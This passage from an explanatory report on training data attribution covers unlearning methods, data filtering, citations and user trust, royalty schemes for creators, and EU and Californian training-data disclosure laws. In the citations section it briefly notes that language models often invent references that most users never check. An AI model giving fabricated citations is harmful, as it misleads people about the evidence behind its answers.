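The term in brackets is the effect of removing *F*, which attribution methods try to estimate. If we knew this effect exactly for every input, we could correct the trained model's outputs to match the retrained model's. We could also compute the effect by subtraction if we had the retrained model.

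*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) uses unlearning to attribute generated images to groups of training images, such as one artistic style. For each group, the method fine-tunes the model trained on all the images to behave as if that group had been absent, then measures how much worse the new model explains a generated image. On CIFAR-10, the method was about 100 times as fast as retraining without each group. Scoring whole groups also avoids the errors that come from adding up the scores of single images.

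### Removing a document or removing a fact

In the moon example, a model that had perfectly unlearned the encyclopedia entry could still give the diameter, having learned it from the worksheet. That is the right result if the goal is to remove the entry's influence, but making the model unable to give the diameter requires removing every document that states or implies it.

*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that process images and text. After the models had unlearned particular people, tests still recovered their medication 99% of the time and their nationality 83% of the time, but their ID numbers only 31% of the time. Many people share a nationality, so the model keeps it as an answer for other people. Some of the difference may also arise because nationalities are far easier to guess than ID numbers. Tests need to run in both directions,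 because a model that no longer gave a person's attribute could sometimes still name the person when given the attribute.

### Predicting what the retrained model would do

Many unlearning methods fine-tune the model to raise its loss on the data it should forget while keeping the loss low on the rest. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, point out that these methods have no target for the loss on each forgotten example. The loss on a forgotten photo, for instance, should rise only to what it would be in a model retrained without the forgotten data. If the remaining data contains many similar photos, the loss should hardly rise. Without a target for each photo, a method will raise the loss too much on some and too little on others.

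Their method, datamodel matching, uses attribution to supply the targets:

1. Fit a datamodel for each input that the fine-tuning will use. As before, this gives every training example *i* a weight β*ᵢ* for that input.
2. Subtract the weights of the unwanted examples from the trained model's output. For an input *x*, the target is

$$h(x)=f_x(\hat\theta)-\sum_{i\in F}\beta_i(x)$$

3. Fine-tune the model until its outputs match these targets, both on the unwanted examples and on a sample of the others.

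Georgiev and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, comparing 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones, and found that their outputs were close. Earlier methods did worse, often worse than leaving the model unchanged. When the researchers used the outputs of real retrained models as targets, the fine-tuning took less than 5% of the computation of retraining.

That figure leaves out the datamodels, which required training between 1,000 and 40,000 classifiers. A developer could reuse the datamodels for later deletions, but would need many deletions to justify the computation. TRAK supplied targets with a thousandth of the computation. The results were further from those of retraining, but still better than those of earlier methods.

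Any mistake in the attribution becomes a mistake in the target. In the moon example, the datamodel gave the encyclopedia entry and the worksheet a weight of 0.5 each. If we remove both, the target is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is correct. If we remove only the encyclopedia entry, the target is 0.5, although a retrained model would still answer correctly. Fine-tuning towards that target would partly remove knowledge the model should have kept.

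Georgiev and colleagues have not extended the method to language models, which would require attributing the score of each of the thousands of tokens a model can choose from. Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning*, also work with classifiers but avoid training thousands of models. They fit simple statistical models to the data with and without the unwanted examples, then use the difference to correct the classifier's outputs. They can limit the average distance from a retrained model, but not the error on any one example.

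Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, use reinforcement learning to lower the attribution scores that link a language model's responses to the unwanted data. To save computation, they replace the attribution method with a classifier that predicts whose data a response came from. They report better results than earlier methods. But the classifier probably measures how closely a response resembles the data more than whether the data caused it. A score of zero also isn't always the right target, because a model retrained without one company's documents might still write something that resembles them.

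### Models with parts that can be dropped

A developer can also plan for deletion by limiting which parts of the model each document can affect. Removing a document then requires only a record of which parts it was used to train. Bourtoule and colleagues' version, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by voting. To delete a document, the developer retrains only the model for its shard. SISA also adds each shard's data in slices and saves the parameters before each new slice, so retraining can start from the last state saved before the document was used.

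On a dataset of purchases, SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each handled eight deletion requests 4.6 times as fast as full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19 points, because each model was trained on too little data for a hard task. Starting from an already trained model reduced the accuracy loss to about two points, but SISA can't then delete anything that the starting model had learned. Dai and Gifford's ablatable image ensembles avoid retraining, but also depend on many separate models.

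In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a language model whose removable parts correspond to whole datasets. It is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has several alternative sub-networks (experts) and a router that chooses some of them for each token. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on public data. Then, for each of seven other datasets, such as news or code, they trained a new expert and its router entry while keeping everything else fixed. No expert trained on another's data, so deleting an expert and its router entry removes everything the model learned from that expert's dataset.

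The full model has 37 billion parameters. It averaged 52.4 on a range of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks. A smaller version with four experts averaged 47.8, while an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the same data at once averaged 51.5. The ordinary model used about twice as much computation, and with equal computation it averaged 46.3. So the loss of quality was modest, at least with a few large datasets.

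Deleting a single news article would still require retraining the news expert, which was trained on 50 billion tokens. If a Reddit post quoted the article, the quotation would remain in the Reddit expert.

Gradient routing makes it possible to remove a topic from a model, rather than a particular dataset. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) set aside part of a network for an unwanted topic and restrict which weights the labelled text on that topic can update. After training, they delete that part. This also works to some extent for unlabelled documents. Once the reserved part has learned the topic, it helps predict unlabelled text on the same topic, so the rest of the network has less to learn from that text. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

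Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much of the targeted knowledge still leaked into the rest of the network. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, routed the Spanish to a small set of weights, and left 20% of it (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted those weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. They used the same method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, which needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training to reach a given quality on other topics.

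In their largest test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 700 million parameters and reserved part of it for a hazardous area of biology. Deleting that part badly damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text too, and they needed a short round of fine-tuning to repair the damage. Nobody has shown that routing works at the scale of current models, and the developer has to choose which topics to route before training begins.

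### Leaving the data out

If the developer knows before training what a model shouldn't learn, the simplest approach is to filter it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for knowledge related to biological threats, training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to review some of these documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

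The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the removed material, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can undo most safeguards added after training. But the models could still use such information if it was in the prompt, so a search tool can supply what filtering removed.

This kind of filtering requires knowing a document's subject, not its effect on a model. Quirke and colleagues' experiment using MAGIC to score individual tokens gives some evidence of what attribution could add. They fine-tuned one of O'Brien and colleagues' strictly filtered models on a mixture that was 85% text on the missing subject. Removing the most influential tenth of the tokens raised the loss about 20 times as much as removing a random tenth.

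So the ranking identified tokens that mattered. But most of the material on the subject stayed in the training data, and a higher loss doesn't mean the model lost the knowledge. The experiment also didn't compare these tokens with ones chosen by a classifier that reads the text. As Rosser and Lee found with bad financial advice, reading the text can work better than attribution when the unwanted content is easy to recognise.

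Removing individual tokens rather than whole documents seems worthwhile. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how much fine-tuning would restore it. In the largest model, removing medical tokens before training made the knowledge 13 times as hard to restore as unlearning it afterwards did, while removing whole documents made it only 1.5 times as hard. Attribution might help find tokens that teach a subject without obviously belonging to it, though nobody has yet shown this in pretraining.

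### Suppression and deletion

Filtering comes too late for a problem discovered in a finished model. Developers usually fine-tune the model to stop producing the unwanted material. In representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), for example, they train it to scramble its hidden states when it processes text on the unwanted topic. Shilov and colleagues compared RMU with filtering and gradient routing by fine-tuning each model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as a model from which biology had never been removed.

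| How they removed biology | Biology tokens needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Gradient routing | 92 million |

The model treated with RMU recovered about seven times as fast as the one trained without biology and related subjects, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still there. The fine-tuning doesn't always have to involve the topic. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) tried to make models forget everything outside a chosen field. After a model was fine-tuned on only 400 examples from a general instruction dataset, attacks that sought harmful answers succeeded about 40% of the time. The paper concludes that its method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them. DebugLM's refusals by source tag are even more plainly suppression,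 since the model answers as before once the tag is removed.

However, slow relearning doesn't prove that a model matches one retrained without the data. *DETER* (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data and also suppressed the learning of medicine during pretraining. This more than doubled the models' resistance to relearning, compared with filtering alone. That is an improvement for a developer worried about misuse, but the models were harder to teach than ones that had never seen the data, so they didn't behave as if the data had merely been absent.

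Many tests of unlearning also use invented facts that researchers have just added by fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that models lose such facts much faster than knowledge from pretraining, which is more entangled with their other knowledge. A method that removes an invented author's biography may therefore be much less effective at removing a real author's.

### When a dataset record is enough

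A developer asked to remove particular documents may need only a good dataset record showing which files to delete before retraining, which shard to retrain, or which expert to drop. If the aim is to remove what the documents say, the developer would also have to search for copies and paraphrases, but neither task requires an influence score.

Attribution is more useful when the developer knows what the model should stop doing but not which training data caused the behavior. It can suggest which data to remove and, as in datamodel matching, what the model should output afterwards. Avoiding retraining in this way would save the most computation for knowledge learned in pretraining, but retraining to check the result is also least practical in that case.

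## What do users, creators and the law gain from disclosed sources?

Developers want to know where a model's behaviour came from so that they can change it, but people outside the company have other reasons to ask. Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) says that attribution helps people understand where information comes from, decide whether to trust it, and credit the people whose work made it possible. One list of sources may not serve all these purposes. Authors Alliance (2026) distinguishes credit, on which an academic's promotion can depend, from provenance, which helps readers judge how reliable something is. In the moon example, the space agency's fact sheet would be the best page for a reader to check, but the agency would have no claim to payment because the model never trained on that page.

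### Do citations make people trust an answer?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers cut each one to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Each citation was a small number that showed a web address only when the participant moved the mouse over it. For 110 of the participants who saw citations, the addresses came from a Google search for the text of the answer. For the other 87, they were random addresses from earlier participants' questions.

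Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted answers more when they came with citations, even random ones, though relevant citations raised trust more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The researchers assigned people to groups at random and the same model answered everyone, so the citations raised trust without improving the answers.

The increase may be less certain than it looks, because the statistical test comparing the groups treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten. Trust was also high for answers without citations, averaging 7.73.

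Participants checked the addresses for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, just under 10%, and more than half never checked any. A random citation looked exactly like a relevant one until someone moved the mouse over it, so the lower trust in random citations presumably came from the minority who looked, unless the groups happened to differ in how trusting they were.

Answers that people checked got lower ratings. People may have checked the answers they already doubted, as Ding and colleagues suggest, so this doesn't show that checking reduces trust. Answers with a random citation that people had checked averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citation. A random citation seems to lose its effect once someone looks at it, but the comparison rests on few answers. "Checking" meant only seeing a web address, and nobody measured what happens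 when people open the page and read it.

This result is a warning about models that name their own sources, because models often invent references and most readers in this experiment would not have noticed. A developer who judged a citation feature by whether users trusted the answers more could conclude that it worked even if the citations were wrong. A better test would mix right and wrong answers and measure whether the citations helped people tell them apart.

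### Checking an answer and explaining it

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the search took place after GPT-4 had written the answers, so the relevant citations could only help a reader check the answers, not explain them. Worledge and colleagues would call these sources corroborative rather than contributive.

Most citations in current products are there so that users can check the answer. *Attribution in the Age of AI* (Hardinges and Bejan, 2026), a Creative Commons post, describes two ways to produce them. Anthropic's assistant Claude divides retrieved pages into chunks, gives each chunk an identifier, and cites the identifiers of those that support its claims. One of its features can copy the supporting passage into the answer word for word. The small Pleias-RAG models write the answer and the supporting quotation together. This is more flexible, but the quotation may not match the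 source exactly.

Hardinges and Bejan argue that with systems like these, missing credit is more a choice by developers than an unavoidable result of the technology. They cite a study by the AI Disclosures Project in which more than 30% of responses from leading models with web search gave no source. Their argument is strongest for retrieved pages and doesn't apply to what the model learned in training.

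A good supporting page is usually enough for a reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true. If an assistant says that a museum opens at nine and the museum's website lists ten, the reader can correct the mistake without knowing which training document caused it. But searching for support after an answer is written tends to find pages that agree with it. If a model learned a wrong figure from a blog and the search finds the same blog, the reader may mistake the matching answer and citation for two pieces of evidence when there is only one. Knowing where the model learned the figure would show that both came from the same blog.

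Users also need to know about training data if they plan to publish what a model writes. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, point out that people may unknowingly plagiarise existing work. Searching the training data for similar wording might reveal this, but finding a page that supports the text's claims wouldn't.

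Musicians who use generative models have the same problem. In *Exploring Musical Roots*, Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo (2024) used audio embeddings to find the training clips most similar to a generated piece. The rankings largely agreed with people's judgments of similarity. The researchers hope such tools will let users learn about the music behind a piece instead of unknowingly borrowing from it. A musician could use the results to avoid copying a song or to credit it, though resemblance doesn't show that the song influenced the model.

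### Paying creators by influence

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, one of the researchers behind DataDignity, has long argued for what he calls data dignity, the idea that people should receive credit, and sometimes money, when AI systems draw on their work. In his 2023 *New Yorker* essay *There Is No A.I.*, he imagined someone asking a model for an animated film about their children and talking cats in a world of oil paint. The system would identify the painters, cat portraitists, voice actors and writers who had influenced the film most, and they would be acknowledged and perhaps paid. Lanier accepted that such a system might at first credit only the few contributors who stood out, and not the billions of people who had each helped a little.

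For creators, the case for disclosing sources is partly about fairness and partly about incentives. Wührl and colleagues observe that creators now have little say in how developers use their data. If a model's output competes with the people whose work it was trained on, and they earn nothing from it, fewer of them may keep producing the work that later models need. A one-off licence fee pays for the use of a work in training, but it doesn't rise if the model turns out to depend on that work.

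Most of the detailed proposals are about music. *Computational Copyright* (2023) proposes Generative Content ID, named after the system YouTube uses to recognise copyrighted material in uploaded videos. It would divide the value of a generated song among training recordings according to their causal influence. Retraining the model to measure that influence isn't feasible, so any working version has to rely on estimates. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market framework for paying creators by attribution, on the grounds that the quality of generated music depends on large catalogues of their recordings.

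Sony has a method for finding which training tracks influenced a generated song. According to Complete Music Update (2026), the researchers make the model unlearn the song, rather than the tracks, and then test how accurately it can still reconstruct each track. The tracks whose scores change most count as the strongest influences. But all the tracks share the same parameters, so unlearning the song can also change how accurately the model reconstructs tracks that had little to do with it.

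Companies already sell both complicated and simple versions of attribution. According to Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works*, Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse promise to track influence inside the model, while LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide divide money in proportion to how much each supplier contributed to the dataset. If a service set aside 10 cents for each song it generated, and its model had trained on 100,000 tracks, an equal split would give each track one ten-thousandth of a cent per song. A split by influence might give half of the money to a handful of tracks.

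### Can the scores support payments?

Attribution scores for single documents are often wrong on large models. Random errors would matter less for royalties than for a lawsuit about one song, because they would partly cancel out over a million songs, but errors that favor the same songs every time would not. *ARIA* (2026) found that some attribution methods for an audio model returned nearly the same training tracks for every query. With such a method, the owners of those tracks would collect royalties on almost everything the model produced.

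*ARIA* also offers a way to catch this failure without retraining, by checking whether the table of scores varies from one query to the next. On a model that generates written notes, where the researchers could compare the scores with real retraining, these checks ranked four attribution methods by reliability in the same order as retraining did. Results on the audio model still varied substantially between methods, and *Computational Copyright* finds that the choice of attribution mechanism affects who earns money.

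Even perfect scores might not support the scheme. In Dai and Gifford's experiments, individual works had less effect on an image as the training set grew. If music models behave the same way, payments based on leave-one-out effects would be close to zero for most tracks. Shapley values would still divide the whole 10 cents, but where thousands of tracks each mattered slightly, the shares could come close to an equal split, which a developer could make with only a list of tracks.

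Suppliers could also exploit whichever rule the service chose. Under an equal split per track, a supplier with 1,000 of the 100,000 tracks gets 1% of the money. If it cut each track into three, it would have 3,000 of 102,000 tracks and get almost 3%. Paying by length would prevent this but would reward suppliers for padding their tracks. If payment depended on leave-one-out effects, someone could upload a close imitation of a rival's hit to lower the original's measured effect. Zheng and colleagues showed that Shapley values are also vulnerable to copying.

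*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) suggests that developers could disclose which works they trained on, and that the parties could then decide separately how to pay for that use. When a user supplies music as a starting point, the software can log it. That log would record exactly what the user supplied, but would leave out everything the model had learned earlier.

Crediting artists without paying them raises fewer of these problems, but crediting the wrong artist can also do harm. Geddes, in *The New Art Forgers*, distinguishes non-attribution, where AI-generated art's debt to human artists goes unacknowledged, from misattribution, where people falsely credit such art to an artist whose work was in the training data. An unreliable attribution tool could reduce non-attribution but increase misattribution. An illustrator might not want her name under a picture she barely influenced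 and would never have drawn. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution (2026)*, which presents a faster attribution method for image models, warns that scores alone don't establish either copying or a right to compensation.

### What the EU and California require

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under the European Commission's template, published in July 2025, a provider gives the size of its training data in very broad ranges and names the large public datasets it used. For material it collected from the web, it describes its crawlers, gives the period of collection, and lists the top 10% of domain names by amount of content collected, or fewer if it is a small company.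 For data licensed from rights holders, it need only state that it has such licences and what kinds of data they cover.

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024. It applies to generative AI systems that the public in California can use. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics that developers must cover. A developer must name the sources or owners of its datasets, say what the data is for, describe the kinds of data, and estimate the number of data points. It must say whether it bought or licensed the datasets, and whether they contain copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information. It must also disclose any cleaning, processing or synthetic data, and the dates when the data was collected and first used. A district court order quoted in *Trade Secrets 2026* (Chambers and Partners, 2026)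 confirms that the statute requires a "high-level summary".

| | EU AI Act | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | General-purpose AI models on the EU market | Generative AI systems available to Californians |
| In force for new releases | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Older releases | Providers have until 2 August 2027 | Covered if released since 1 January 2022 |
| Websites | Domains that supplied the most content | Sources or owners of datasets |
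| Individual works | No list required | No list required |
| Sources of a single output | Not required | Not required |
| Enforcement | Commission can fine providers from August 2026 | No penalty of its own; the state can probably use its Unfair Competition Law |

Both laws therefore require only summaries of dataset records. Suppose a novelist has published short stories on a popular fiction website. An EU summary might show that a developer collected pages from that site, but it wouldn't show whether her stories were among them or whether they influenced anything the model wrote. If she had published them on her own small website, that site might well fall below the cut-off and be left out of the summary.

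The Californian summaries can be even vaguer. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary sorts the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, partnerships, users, human trainers and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. Readers can't tell from it which model was trained on which source. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, lists similarly broad categories.

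Lists of individual works are much more useful to creators. CDM's *Music in training sets is the new Spotify Wrapped* describes musicians finding their own recordings through a search tool that *The Atlantic* built. But the tool can only search public training sets. In a lawsuit over its training data, Google would neither confirm nor deny what it had used. A developer that relies on public datasets can therefore attract complaints that a more secretive competitor avoids.

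### The challenge to AB 2013

xAI sued California in December 2025, three days before the first deadline. It argues that the law forces it to speak about how it builds Grok, in breach of the First Amendment, that the wording is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation. Its complaint, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), describes training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public".

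On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-data law while xAI's case against it continues. He accepted that xAI could sue because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. But he found xAI's chances of winning too low to justify blocking the law. He treated the training-data summaries it requires as probably commercial speech, which the state can regulate more easily than political speech, and found the trade-secret claim too abstract. In his order, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

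xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where the case is number 26-1591. The judges heard arguments on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. They are considering only whether to suspend the law for xAI in the meantime. The law remains in force, and no court has finally decided whether it is constitutional.

Much depends on how strictly the judges test the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. California replies that the summaries are facts about a product that help customers choose between models. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general calling this "classic commercial speech". The Supreme Court's Zauderer doctrine gives states more freedom to require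 such factual statements. The Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, also argues for a relaxed test on its page on the case, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), and says that the law doesn't appear to burden xAI's speech unduly.

According to LawAI, a legal research institute, xAI wants the court to limit Zauderer to disclosures that prevent deception in advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. That would put other laws in doubt, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers of advanced models to publish safety information. It could also affect financial and environmental disclosures unrelated to AI. The court could instead rule more narrowly against AB 2013. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, and the law's twelve open-ended topics don't set a clear limit.

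### What disclosure costs

xAI's argument about trade secrets has some force. Developers compete partly through their choice of data, and the company says that even a partial account could show rivals what to collect. How much a summary gives away depends on its detail. A rival learns nothing from the words "public internet data", but could learn a good deal from the name of an obscure collection of engineering manuals. Unfortunately, an engineer who wrote one of those manuals would need the same detail. California's lawyers say that xAI has not identified any specific secret that the law would make it publish, which is easier to believe of summaries as general as the current ones.

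Privacy could suffer if developers disclosed much more than a summary of their training data. A summary that mentions forum posts exposes nobody in particular, but a public index of every training document might let a stranger search for a person's name and find a post that its author had since deleted. Keeping everything secret doesn't protect people either. In MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), a group of researchers and policy organisations warn that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal or copyrighted material, and test questions that inflate a model's scores. People could benefit from a private way to ask whether a developer holds their data, which wouldn't require publishing it.

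Disclosure also makes developers easier to sue. A novelist who sees a pirate library listed in a developer's data summary has much stronger grounds for a claim than one who only suspects that the developer copied her books. This is why the novelist wants disclosure, but it also gives developers a reason to describe their data as vaguely as the law permits. Large companies can afford settlements more easily than small ones. Section 1202 of US copyright law, for example, restricts removing authors' names and similar information from their works. Authors Alliance fears that the threat of ruinous claims under this section could protect the largest AI companies from smaller competitors.

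A vague or incomplete record of training data is hard to challenge from outside. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used for training. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge doubted that there were only nine. The plaintiffs could raise the problem because Meta had to name specific magazine issues in court. If Meta had only published a summary that mentioned "magazines", nobody could have shown that it was incomplete.
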